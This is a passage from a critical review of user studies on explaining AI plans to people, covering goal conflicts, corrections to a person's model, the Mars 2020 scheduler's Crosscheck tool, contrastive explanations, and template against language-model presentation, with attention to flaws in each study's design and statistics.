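Fouilhé and colleagues use goal conflicts and corrections to answer six types of question. They drew these types from an interview at a manufacturing company with the future users of an explainable planning system. These users wanted to know why a goal was missing, whether they could add it and what they would have to give up. None of the six types concerns what happened during execution, which was the largest category in the household survey. This fits the users' job, which is to choose between possible plans rather than to watch a robot carry one out. However, the list comes from a single company and does not include how often each question arises.

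The program assumes that someone who asks whether a goal is possible does not want to give up anything already in the plan. This assumption is supported by sample answers from human planners, in which no one considered giving anything up.

People without this experience may not know what to ask. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users often struggled to form questions and asked only a narrow range. The researchers added a program that suggests questions, and in the main study participants took 61.7% of their 1,679 questions from its suggestions. Participants often asked whether they could add more goals while keeping the current ones, a question the program frequently suggested. Logs from such a system are therefore weak evidence of what people would ask without help.

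Other interviews concern AI systems in general. Winikoff and colleagues describe a study in which Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers at IBM, using a bank of questions about a system's data, outputs, performance and reasoning. In another, Hoffman and colleagues found that people take on different points of view at different times, including those of jobs other than their own. This is a problem for systems that use a person's job title to decide what to explain. Hoffman's interviewees also valued examples of unusual cases and access to the developers and to trusted experts in their own field, none of which is provided by a program that explains one plan at a time.

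### A scoresheet for explanations

Winikoff and colleagues used this research to design a one-page scoresheet for assessing a system or specifying what it should explain. It records:

- whether users have access to the source code, any training data, the developers and trusted experts;
- how reliable the explanations are, and what the developers have done to make them so;
- whether there is general information about how the system works and how well;
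- whether explanations of particular decisions can vary between individuals, allow follow-up questions, and indicate the system's confidence and how far the explanation generalises;
- which concepts the explanations use, such as goals, beliefs or preferences;
- which questions the system answers about the past, the future and hypothetical situations;
- whether it produces the answers automatically.

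Reliability here means faithfulness, which an assessor marks as high or low. The best evidence for a high mark is that the explanation comes directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of its reasoning. An assessor can also look for two situations in which the system behaves differently but its explanation mentions only what they have in common. Suppose the hospital robot takes the lift on Monday and the corridor on Tuesday, and the lift is working on both days. If the robot explains Monday's choice by saying that the lift was working, the explanation leaves out whatever made the difference.

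The item on individual customisation is ticked if two people who ask the same question can get different answers, each relevant to the person who asked. A system that told the nurse about the locked door and the porter about the flood would qualify. A system that gave both the same reason at different levels of detail might also qualify. The tick doesn't distinguish these cases, and Winikoff and colleagues suggest recording the form and extent of customisation separately.

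They tried the scoresheet on six systems. One was a planner for a mobile service robot that does tasks such as serving coffee with sugar. It logs what it did and why, so its developers can answer many kinds of question reliably, but they have to assemble each answer by hand. An owner who wanted to know why the coffee took so long would have to contact the developers. Another was a simulated search-and-rescue system that controls drones using explicit goals and plans. It also logs its reasons, but it produces answers from the logs automatically.

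For comparison, they asked ChatGPT to recommend things to do in a city and explain its choices. It answered a wide range of questions without help from developers, but they found no information about whether its explanations reflected its actual reasons. If they had counted only the types of question each system answers, ChatGPT would have looked much like the two systems that work from logs.

Only Winikoff and colleagues have used the scoresheet, so nobody knows whether other assessors would fill it in the same way. The scoresheet also records what a system offers rather than whether people understand it.

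### Two demonstrated systems

Bercher, Richter and colleagues built a home-theatre assistant that plans how to connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television, and explains its steps through causal links. *Advanced User Assistance for Setting Up a Home Theater* presents the assistant as a demonstration of their approach.

Bercher and colleagues treat presenting a plan and explaining it as separate problems. To present a plan, they put the steps in an order that people will find natural and illustrate each step with pictures of the devices. The level of detail in the instructions can depend on the user's background knowledge. Explanations are for people who still have questions about a step after seeing the presentation.

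The team tested the explanations with 59 people, using a slide show that looked interactive but always ran in the same order. Twenty-nine people received only instructions, and the other 30 also received two explanations at fixed points. The longer one gave the purpose of a step, which was to send the Blu-ray player's video signal to the television, and traced the signal through an adapter, two cables and the amplifier. People's average confidence that they had connected everything correctly was 4.50 out of 5 with explanations and 4.66 without, although the team had expected explanations to raise it. The group with explanations also rated the assistant lower overall, at 25.8 out of 30 against 27.4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

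Confidence was a poor guide to success, since some people felt certain even when they had forgotten some of the cables. The builders suggest that people had little use for an argument when they could turn the devices on and see whether they worked. They also note that nobody had requested the explanations, which appeared after the instructions they referred to. Most participants complained about the computer voice that read everything aloud, and most of the comments praised the photographs with the right sockets highlighted. The trial is evidence against interrupting people with explanations, but it provides little evidence about how useful the same explanations would be to someone who had asked for them.

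The plan in the trial used an adapter. Someone could easily ask why there was no direct cable, which causal links cannot explain.

The second system is for transit dispatchers who assign passengers to vehicles with the help of a planner. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and spends most of its effort on the options that look best. In *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, dispatchers fill in one of three kinds of question template:

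- whether the plan will meet some requirement, such as picking a passenger up on time;
- why the planner did not choose another vehicle;
- what would happen if the dispatcher used an alternative that the planner had barely explored.

For the first two kinds, the program checks the simulated futures against requirements such as vehicle capacity and arrival times, and reports the results in fixed sentences. In one example, it warns that a passenger may arrive late in about 10% of the simulations, with an average delay of 23 minutes, mainly because the vehicle has about four other stops to make first. For the third kind, the planner runs a further search. This gives the dispatcher a better comparison, but its results cannot be the reason the planner rejected the alternative, because the search took place after that decision.

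The templates exclude questions that don't bear directly on the planning problem, so the study could not show what else dispatchers might want to know. Its evidence comes from a questionnaire rather than use in a dispatch office. Eighty-two people read five scenarios and rated these explanations above a map and a picture of the search tree. The explanations were meant for dispatchers without technical knowledge, but about 60% of the participants knew at least the basics of the search method. Participants who didn't know the basics favoured the explanations by a wider margin.

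### A tool in daily use

*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a planning tool for the Mars rover Perseverance that went beyond demonstration. Crosscheck explains the output of a scheduler called Copilot. Science planners give Copilot a list of activities with constraints, and it schedules each one. Every activity on the list is mandatory, so the planners' main question is why an activity was left out of the schedule.

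Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. Crosscheck therefore first finds the point in this order where the failed activity stops fitting. It runs the scheduler again with the failed activity and only the first half of the activities before it. If the failed activity fits, the obstacle is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this narrows the search to a single step.

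Crosscheck then looks for the smallest combination of constraints that leaves no suitable time. Suppose the rover may take a photograph only between 9 and 11 o'clock, but must first finish a drive that ends at noon. Each constraint allows some times, but no time satisfies both, so Crosscheck reports the pair. It checks single constraints first, then pairs, then groups of three, and has never needed a larger group in realistic plans. This is similar to a goal conflict, but between the constraints on one activity.

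Energy shortages are harder to attribute, because many activities may have drained the battery. Crosscheck lists them all, starting with the one that used the most energy. If the battery was full at some point, activities before then can't have caused the shortage, but the list still includes them. Agrawal and colleagues planned to remove them in a later version.

A correct explanation may also reveal only the first obstacle. After the planners change a constraint, an activity that Copilot places later may block the same request, and then they have to consult Crosscheck again.

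Agrawal and colleagues held weekly test sessions with the science planners during development. They report that users could usually see what to change just by reading Crosscheck's notes. Some terms were unfamiliar to people without a background in scheduling, and users had to know that Copilot works in order of priority to understand everything on the screen. This is an exception to Fox and colleagues' advice that explanations should usually not describe the planner's search, because when a scheduler never revises its earlier choices, the order in which it makes them can be the reason an activity fails. The sessions are good evidence that the tool answers its users' questions, but Agrawal and colleagues do not compare the planners' performance with and without it.

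*Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that by March 2021 the mission was using Copilot in daily ground operations, with Crosscheck as part of the same system. A second scheduler, which would run on the rover, was still in development. A series of talks at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in late 2024 and early 2025 covered the onboard planner, its ground tools and its rollout.

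In the 2020 version, Crosscheck identified the constraints that clashed but did not suggest new values for them. The science planners had to choose a solution using knowledge that the scheduler lacked. For example, they could often widen the period in which an activity was allowed to start, but could not realistically change which of the rover's instruments it needed.

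## Experiments that vary what is explained

The Mars planners could usually see from Crosscheck what to change, but they might have found the same changes by trial and error. An experiment can settle this by giving people the same task with different explanations. Some experiments score people's choices or judgements against a right answer. Others only ask people to rate the explanations.

### An explanation against none

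#### Which goals conflict

When no plan can achieve all of a person's goals, learning which goals conflict should help them choose better. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested this in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* with 40 people on each of three problems. They later reported results for 100 people per problem in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022).

| Problem | Goals | Conflicts | Why goals conflict | Advantage with explanations (100 people) |
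|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | Opening and pick-up times | Significant throughout |
| Deliveries by two trucks | 15 | 37 | Limited fuel | Significant from 15 minutes |
| A Mars rover | 14 | 102 | Limited power and time | Not significant |

Participants ticked the goals that the next plan had to achieve, and the planner returned a plan or reported that there was none. They could repeat this as often as they liked. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, but the planner did not use these, so participants had to find a valuable combination themselves. Everyone received £5, plus a bonus of up to £2.50 depending on their score. Half the participants could also ask why a plan left out a goal or why there was no plan, and the program answered with the relevant conflicts between goals. The other half could discover conflicts only by trying combinations.

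The researchers measured performance by tracking each person's best score so far throughout the half hour. On the family afternoon problem, people who could ask questions were ahead throughout. On the delivery problem, both groups made similar progress at first, but those without explanations slowed down sooner. On the rover problem, people with explanations improved faster early on, but the others caught up. Eifler and colleagues attribute this to the problem's difficulty. The advantage looked larger among people who had already used the tool on another problem, but it was still not significant.

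The comparison is biased in favour of the explanations because the researchers removed anyone who had access to the questions but never asked one, which was a quarter of the first-time users in that group. In the smaller study, this rule removed 9 of the 29 newcomers with access to questions on the delivery problem. People who ignore a feature they have just read about may also put less effort into the task, and the researchers had no way to remove similar people from the other group. A fairer analysis would count everyone who could have asked a question. The result for the family afternoon is less affected because the smaller study removed nobody there, but most of the participants had already taken part in the delivery problem, where the rule had removed the people who asked nothing.

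Participants in the larger study gave the explanations an average helpfulness rating of 6 out of 7 for all three problems, including the rover problem, where the explanations had no significant effect on scores. A designer who had collected only ratings would have concluded that the explanations worked equally well for all three.

The program also told participants when a goal they asked about would fit into the current plan. Anyone who followed this advice gained points without having to understand a conflict. The experiment does not separate the benefit of this advice from the benefit of learning which goals conflict.

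In the smaller study, Eifler and colleagues asked the people without explanations what they would have liked to know. Seven wanted to know which goals conflict. Thirteen asked about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package somewhere for the other to collect. A list of conflicts would not have helped these thirteen, because what they lacked was a fact about the planner's model. Another participant asked why so many goals were incompatible with taking the grandmother shopping, which a list of conflicts does not explain either. Among the people who did receive explanations, three were unsure whether achieving one goal in a conflict ruled out one of the others or all of them. (Giving up any one of the goals is enough.)

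Fouilhé and colleagues later used a larger version of the family-afternoon problem to study presentation as well, comparing template and language-model interfaces.

#### What the alternatives would cost

Many choices are a matter of degree, unlike goal conflicts, which are all or nothing. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) studied a delivery robot whose planner looks for the plan with the lowest weighted total of travel time, expected number of collisions and intrusion into private areas. The planning problem is a Markov decision process, in which the results of actions are uncertain but their probabilities are known.

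For each objective on which the robot's plan could do better, the program searches for an alternative that does noticeably better on it. It considers only alternatives that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. It then fills in a template to say what the alternative would gain, what it would lose, and that the gain is not worth the loss. If the hospital's planner counted using the lift as a disturbance to patients, its explanation might be: "I could avoid the lift by taking the ramp instead. However, this would take two minutes longer. I decided not to do that because avoiding the lift is not worth the extra time."

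Ninety-nine people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk completed the experiment properly. Each received a list of prices, such as one dollar for every second of travel, and judged in three scenarios whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios it was not, because the planner had used different weights. All participants saw the plan on a map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 of them also saw explanations with one to three alternatives.

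The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8. For a typical participant and question, the regression implies the following chances of a correct judgement.

| Robot's priorities | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

People who had no explanation and faced a robot with the wrong priorities therefore did no better than guessing. This is also when a person most needs to notice that something is wrong.

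In Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment, the explanations also raised participants' confidence, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants made more mistakes when the robot had the wrong priorities than when it had the right ones, but they were just as confident, so measuring only confidence would not have revealed the difference.

The benefit may come from the alternatives rather than the account of the planner's reasoning. Participants knew the prices and could use a calculator, so they could work out whether an alternative was cheaper in total, in which case the robot's plan could not be the best. They needed the alternative's figures for this, but not the robot's opinion that the gain was not worth the loss. A third group, given the alternatives without that opinion, would show whether the opinion adds any benefit.

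#### Explanations that give away the answer

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Each person judged two plans under each of four conditions. A conventional planner produced the plans in one condition, and the language model GPT-4o produced them in the other three.

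| Source of the plans | Correct plans | When participants judged them | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | All | Before learning whether they were correct | 1.76 |
| Language model | Half | Before learning whether they were correct | 1.52 |
| Language model with explanations | Half | After learning whether they were correct | 1.76 |
| Language model with revisions | Half | After seeing a revised version | 1.38 |

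The explanations appear to raise accuracy from 1.52 to 1.76, a statistically significant difference. The third column undermines this result. Before deciding whether to accept a plan, a participant might read an explanation stating that the plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move ball 4 from room 4 to room 1. To score full marks, participants only had to repeat what they had just read. They still gave the wrong answer about one time in eight, which suggests that some were not reading closely.

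A test of the explanations would have to avoid telling participants whether the plan meets the goal. For example, the text could trace where each ball ends up and leave participants to compare this with the goal. For correct plans, the explanations in the experiment stated only that the plan met the goal.

The trust ratings allow a fairer comparison, because in both conditions people rated the planner again after learning whether its plan was correct. Explanations made no significant difference to these ratings, though with 30 participants the experiment could have missed a small effect. It is also unclear why explanations should have raised trust, since knowing exactly where a plan fails is not a reason to trust a planner that is wrong half the time. After learning the results, participants rated their trust in the conventional planner at 6.27 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the language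 model without explanations.

Chen and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a language model's own, possibly mistaken, account of its plans.

### One kind of content against another

#### Corrections to a map

According to model reconciliation, people need only the facts that make a plan look right to them. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this in an imaginary search-and-rescue mission, in which a robot inside a damaged building reports to a commander whose map is outdated. They compared three kinds of explanation. The first listed every difference between the robot's map and the commander's. The second, a minimally complete explanation, gave the fewest corrections that make the route look optimal. The third gave only corrections that concern the robot's own route, which show that the route is usable but not always that it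 is the best.

In the first experiment, 22 students played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve students had to make each route correct and optimal on that map, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten had the same task but also had to use as little information as possible. Most of their explanations were minimally complete.

This result does not fit easily with Miller's conclusion that people expect a few selected causes and offer them unprompted. The maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit, so a full list took little effort. People may select causes mainly when giving more of them takes time or effort. The experiment is weak evidence that people naturally explain by correcting someone's beliefs, because the instructions told participants to mark corrections.

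More participants agreed that the corrections were necessary than agreed that they were sufficient, and many added notes. Some compared the cost of the route with the cost of others, or pointed out a route that the commander might have expected. Others left out a correction when the robot had already completed the route. A commander who has watched the robot drive down a corridor can work out that the corridor is clear.

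In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each route was optimal or merely usable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. If they asked about a route that was optimal for the robot, the program chose one of the three kinds of explanation at random. After a full list or a minimally complete explanation, most people recognised that the route was optimal. After corrections to the robot's route alone, most drew the conclusion those corrections supported, which on some maps was only that the route was usable.

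The robot's route was optimal on those maps too. Chakraborti and colleagues counted "usable" as the right answer because it followed from what the participants knew. But people who reasoned well from an incomplete explanation underrated the plan. This is good evidence that differences in content can change people's judgements, even when everything in both explanations is true.

The experiment cannot show how much any of the explanations helped, because no group judged the same routes without access to them. Participants chose when to ask for an explanation, and they did not ask in about 40% of the cases in which a route looked wasteful on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues had reported earlier that people seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked much more often than the other. A program that waits for questions may therefore leave many people with a mistaken view of the plan.

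The same report shows how much a route's cost can rise when a planner avoids explanations by doing what people expect. On average, the optimal routes had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that needed no corrections had an average cost of 16. A compromise with one correction had a cost of 8.5.

Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game. This was self-reported, and because there was no comparison group, the increase could be due to practice with the game as much as to the explanations.

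#### Another plan, with and without a comparison

Asking a question such as "why not the ramp?" makes sense only if the answer helps the person compare two plans. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* describes an experiment in which 20 volunteers questioned a warehouse plan by forcing alternatives into it. All of them saw the alternative plan beside the original. For ten of them, the screen also coloured the differences between the plans and highlighted the costs.

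Those ten gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others. They also asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7, and spent about three minutes longer with the system. Krarup and colleagues did not test whether either group understood the plan better or could improve it.

They report a p-value of about one in ten million for the difference in satisfaction. With only twenty participants, their test statistic would not give a value that small. The value is consistent with counting each person's answers to several statements as if they came from different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

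This experiment also mixed content with presentation. The plans listed each action's start time and duration, so a patient reader could have found the differences between them, and worked out how long each plan took, without any highlighting. Much of what differed between the groups was therefore presentation, by Larkin and Simon's definition. Both groups also received an alternative plan, so the experiment cannot show whether such a plan is worth having.

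The comments are more useful for deciding what an explanation should contain. Krarup and colleagues asked participants who used the full system what they expected from a good explanation. These participants liked seeing how a change affected the plan, but several also wanted reasons. One asked for an explanation of "the rules for the plan", another asked for "the logic behind the reason" for a particular action, and a third expected an argument for using one thing over anything else. A user who sees two plans side by side can tell that the alternative takes longer, but still has to work out why.

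These requests resemble those of the thirteen people in Eifler and colleagues' study who wanted to know what the trucks were allowed to do. In both experiments, people had access to examples of what the planner could achieve but not to the rules behind them. A program could find many of these rules in the planner's model, but neither system let people ask for them.

### More content against less

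Young (1999), in *Using Grice's Maxim of Quantity to Select the Content of Plan Descriptions*, applied Grice's rule about saying enough but no more to written instructions. Young's program searched for a short description from which a reader could still reconstruct the plan. People who followed its instructions made fewer errors and achieved more of their goals than people given instructions from other methods. This test of performance supports leaving out what people can fill in for themselves. But the instructions told people what to do, not why, and a reader may find it easier to fill in a missing step than a missing reason.

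Later experiments on the length of explanations have mostly collected opinions. They concern belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that choose among ready-made plans according to their goals and beliefs. A reason for an action can be a goal, a belief or a preference for one option over another. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) surveyed people and found evidence that they considered explanations with only one such reason too short.

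#### Every reason or only the ones that make a difference

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared full explanations, which give every reason for an action, with contrastive ones, which give only the reasons that separate it from a particular alternative, called the foil. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation contains six reasons, including that Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, is not in her office and that the agent prefers the kitchen's coffee to a shop's. If someone asks why the agent did not borrow a colleague's card, the contrastive explanation keeps only two of the six: the agent has its own card and prefers to use it.

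The more reasons a full explanation has, the more a contrastive explanation shortens it. In a simulation with 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons.

To learn how people judged full and contrastive explanations, Winikoff surveyed participants recruited through Prolific and analysed 104 responses. Each participant read about three actions of a pancake-making robot and three of a rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation for each action.

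| Action | Reasons in the contrastive explanation | Which kind people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes the batter by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips a pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| Drone flies towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
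| Drone hands over supplies | It has reached the responder with the supplies, which are still undelivered | No clear preference |
| Drone flies towards the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | No clear preference |

In the two cases where people preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation left out the reason that most people would probably give first. The explanation for flipping the pancake omitted that the first side was ready, and the one for flying to the charging station omitted that the battery was low. The program had generated these explanations to answer why the robot used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake, and why the drone flew to the charging station rather than charging at once. If participants had a different question in mind, the explanations left out the answer.

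It is hard to know which foil the person has in mind, as with the nurse who was thinking of the corridor. Winikoff suggests letting users state the foil. When a program has to guess, the full explanation is safer because it is more likely to contain the reason the person wants.

Preference did not match the other ratings. People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones. Their median trust ratings were 3.5 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, while the medians for people who read full explanations were between 3.0 and 3.17. People who read no explanations gave median ratings of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those of either group. The groups rated the quality of the explanations and their level of detail about the same.

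For flipping the pancake and flying to the charging station, people who read full explanations were also less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Yet for these same two actions, people preferred the full explanation when they saw both kinds side by side. So asking people which explanation they like is a poor way to predict how an explanation will affect their opinion of the system.

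Part of the full explanations' disadvantage may come from how they read. One included both "I want to make pancake mix" and "I want to make pancakes". In the two scenarios where the drone was delivering supplies, the full explanation also mentioned a task to guide the responder, which did not match what participants had read about the situation. The contrastive explanations omitted this reason. The drop in trust may therefore be a reaction to clumsy or confusing text, and a better-written full explanation might not cause it.

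All of these measures recorded opinions, including the question of whether the system had done the right thing. Both systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so higher trust happened to be justified. If one of them had made a mistake, a good explanation would have lowered trust in it. The survey cannot show whether the shorter explanations would have helped people notice a mistake or made them less likely to look for one.

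Two studies that Winikoff cites come closer to measuring decisions. Omeiza and colleagues gave people explanations of a self-driving car's actions. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why?", but people who received them were better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss. Kaptein and colleagues found that people were less likely to follow a system's recommendations when it explained them. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the recommendations were right for those people.

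### Content that has changed decisions

Facts about alternatives are the best-supported additions to an explanation. In two of Eifler and colleagues' three problems, people chose more valuable plans when they could ask which goals conflicted. In another experiment, people were better at spotting a robot with the wrong priorities when they could see the costs of other routes. In both experiments, people could use the information immediately, by changing the goals or rejecting the plan. Omissions can also mislead people. In the search-and-rescue game, leaving out a correction led them to underrate an optimal route.

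The evidence is weaker for limiting an explanation to the reasons that separate an action from a foil. Apart from Omeiza and colleagues' result about responsibility, it consists mainly of ratings, which depend on whether the program has guessed the right foil. None of these experiments isolates the effect of that guess. Researchers could isolate it by giving two groups true explanations of equal length, only one of which concerns the alternative people had in mind. In the hospital, they could tell half of the nurses that the corridor door is locked and the other half that the service passage is flooded, then count how many in each group send for the key.

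## Experiments that vary how the explanation is presented

Krarup and colleagues coloured the differences between two warehouse plans, which mainly varied the presentation, but they did not test people's understanding. Other researchers have compared templates with dialogue, pictures with text, and different orders of presenting an explanation. Some of them also scored people's understanding or choices.

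### Templates and dialogue

Fouilhé and colleagues came closest to testing presentation alone. All 131 participants worked on the family-afternoon task with 19 goals and 224 conflicts, and the same program computed the answers to their questions from the same conflicts and corrections (sets of goals to give up). Sixty-five participants received the answers through templates. They clicked on a goal that the plan left out, chose a question from a fixed list, and received a fixed sentence listing every computed answer. The other 66 typed questions in their own words or clicked on suggested ones, and a language model worded the replies.

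Each goal was worth between one and three points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination that a plan could achieve. They received £4.20 and could earn a bonus of up to £5. The 19 goals were worth 37 points in total, but the best achievable combination was worth 27. It left out six goals, including a drink with friends, which was worth three points, so participants could not have found it simply by keeping the most valuable goals. The language model had no information about the points. It could identify which goals clashed, but participants had to decide which to drop.

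| | Templates | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (best possible: 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Correlation between questions asked and score | −0.16 (not significant) | 0.33 (significant) |

The difference in scores was not significant. Scores varied so widely within each group that the dialogue could have had any effect from lowering them by about one point to raising them by almost two. People in the dialogue group seemed to reach good scores in fewer attempts, but this difference was also not significant, and it disappeared when Fouilhé and colleagues compared the groups minute by minute. They suggest that people used the time saved by making fewer attempts to talk. Fewer attempts would still be useful where each new plan takes hours to compute.

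The dialogue group did not choose measurably better plans, but they agreed significantly more strongly that the explanations had helped them improve their plans and had made the task easier. The language model had instructions to be nice and to invite further questions, so its tone may explain part of the difference in ratings.

The correlation between asking and scoring is harder to interpret. Fouilhé and colleagues take it as a sign that conversational explanations build on one another, so people who engage with them more gain more. Another possible explanation is that keen or able people both ask more and score more. That would normally produce a correlation in the template group too, but there the number of questions measured something different. Someone with six goals missing from the plan had to ask about each one separately, so a high count could mean that the person was either thorough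 or lost. Even in the dialogue group, the number of questions accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

#### How the content changed with the form

The two groups drew on the same conflicts and corrections but learned different things from them. People in the dialogue group often asked whether any other goal would fit, and the program then checked every goal that the plan left out. As a result, the average person's 11.4 questions triggered 41.7 queries. The dialogue group received nearly twice as many computed answers as the template group while asking half as many questions.

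The language model version also offered several things the templates did not. Its suggested questions took account of the current plan and the conversation so far, which gave people a hint about what was worth finding out. The model received both the conflicts and the corrections whatever the question, so a person who asked why a goal was missing could also learn how to fit it in. It could also summarise a long list of conflicts and answer questions about the task itself.

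A patient user of the templates could have obtained most of the same facts by clicking through the goals one at a time, but few people would have done so in 15 minutes. This fits Larkin and Simon's distinction between what a reader could infer and what a reader can infer easily. But it also means that the study compares two complete interfaces rather than two wordings. Fouilhé and colleagues add that the menus and buttons may have had their own effects.

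Most of these differences favour the dialogue, although the language model sometimes misread a question. The scores were still notably close. Half of the conversations ended after one question and one reply, so many people used the dialogue much as they would have used a template. A stricter test could record which computed answers each person received in a dialogue, then show exactly those answers to someone else as template sentences.

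### Fixed sentences and generated ones

People who could only read explanations, and not ask questions in their own words, have tended to prefer templates. Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, showed 21 people from robotics companies and universities three scenarios with an autonomous vessel. Each scenario had a map, a summary of events, a question and three possible answers. Participants chose the answer they thought best conveyed the vessel's state, without knowing the source of any answer. They chose a template written by experts 70% of the time and a language model's text 15% of the time. In most of the remaining cases they liked both equally.

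The preference for templates is weaker than these figures suggest, because two of the three answers were templates. When participants picked a single type, they chose a template 82% of the time, but picking at random would have given a template two times in three. The answers also differed in content, since the experts had written templates that covered many reasons with little detail about each. The language models were much weaker than current ones, so the result may not carry over to newer systems.

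A second comparison had a similar result. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) discusses a system that gives a language model a description of a robot's behaviour tree (a branching set of rules that controls what the robot does next) and lets people ask about it. The paper mentions a follow-up study in which users found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than templates. Like the vessel study, it appears to have measured opinions rather than performance.

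These results may be consistent with the high ratings for dialogue in the family-afternoon study. People in that study could type any question and ask the program to check many goals at once, and they may have valued that freedom more than the wording of the replies.

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021), an older experiment, measured what people could do with explanations. Participants watched simulations of a robot failing at its task and tried to work out how to help it. One group received explanations written by the researchers, another received explanations generated by a trained model, and a third received none. Both kinds of explanation described the situation and what the robot had done before the failure. People with the written explanations improved significantly more at finding the solution than people with none (p = 0.038). The same comparison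 for the generated explanations just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.060), and the two groups with explanations hardly differed. The experiment gives no sign that a human has to write the explanations for people to be able to help the robot, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group, it could have missed a fairly large difference between the two kinds.

Generated text also varies more than template text. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* measured the length and readability of its rewritten plan comparisons but did not run a user study. A few of the rewrites were a short summary followed by bullet points. One was 941 words long and scored far worse on readability than the stilted text it was meant to improve. An experiment that compares templates with a language model therefore compares one fixed form with a range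 of forms, and the average result may describe few of them.

### Pictures and text

Model reconciliation produces a list of corrections to a person's beliefs, which most researchers have shown as text. Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021), in *VizXP*, tested whether pictures would make the corrections easier to understand. All participants learned a task in which trucks and aeroplanes carry a package between two cities, but the description contained a deliberate mistake so that the researchers could be certain what participants believed. For some participants it omitted the rule that planes fly only between hubs, and for others it put the package in the wrong place at the start.

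Participants first made a plan that worked under the faulty description. They then learned that the description contained an error, received the correction, answered seven questions about it and tried to repair their plan. Of the 200 participants, 30 failed to produce a working first plan and one failed the attention checks, leaving 169.

In the picture display, a map showed the cities, vehicles and package, and animated the person's own plan. A diagram beside it listed what each step required and used colours to mark requirements that were missing or wrong. The same screen also showed the correction as text, so the experiment compared text alone with text plus pictures.

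| | Text | Pictures and text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 4.76 | 5.40 |
| People who repaired their plan | 62.7% | 69.8% |
| Average time to repair it | 251 seconds | 203 seconds |

Only the difference in comprehension, a gain of about 13%, is significant (p = 0.022). The exact p-value is uncertain because the test lists 193 people rather than 169. Kumar and colleagues had hoped for a benefit partly because, in education research, adding pictures to written instructions raised students' test results by a median of 89%.

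Kumar and colleagues report that the pictures helped people with a background in computer science most, and the averages imply that almost all of the benefit went to them. With text alone, the computer science group answered 4.34 questions correctly on average, and everyone else answered about 5.17. With pictures, both groups answered about 5.40, so people without that background gained less than a quarter of a question. Nothing in the design explains why the computer science group did so badly with text alone, and it may be chance.

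The kind of fact mattered about as much as how it was presented. In both conditions, people answered roughly 0.6 more questions correctly when the correction was about the package's location than when it was about the rule for hubs, although the questions may not have been equally hard.

Much of what the pictures added was presentation, by Larkin and Simon's definition. A reader who knew that planes fly only between hubs could find the step that broke the rule by going through the plan, but the display marked that step in colour. The groups also differed before they received any correction. The picture group had made their first plan with the same display, while the others had worked with a list of steps in which the program marked mistakes. Kumar and colleagues did this so that nobody had to learn a new display partway through the experiment, but the picture group may simply have understood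 the delivery task better as a result. A third group, with pictures for the first plan and text for the correction, would separate the two effects.

Eleven people answered at least six of the seven comprehension questions correctly but failed to repair their plans. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to slips and conclude that the questions measure understanding better than the repairs do. Another reading is that a person can know a corrected fact without being able to plan with it. If so, the comprehension scores overstate how useful the pictures are.

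### The order in which a robot tells its plan

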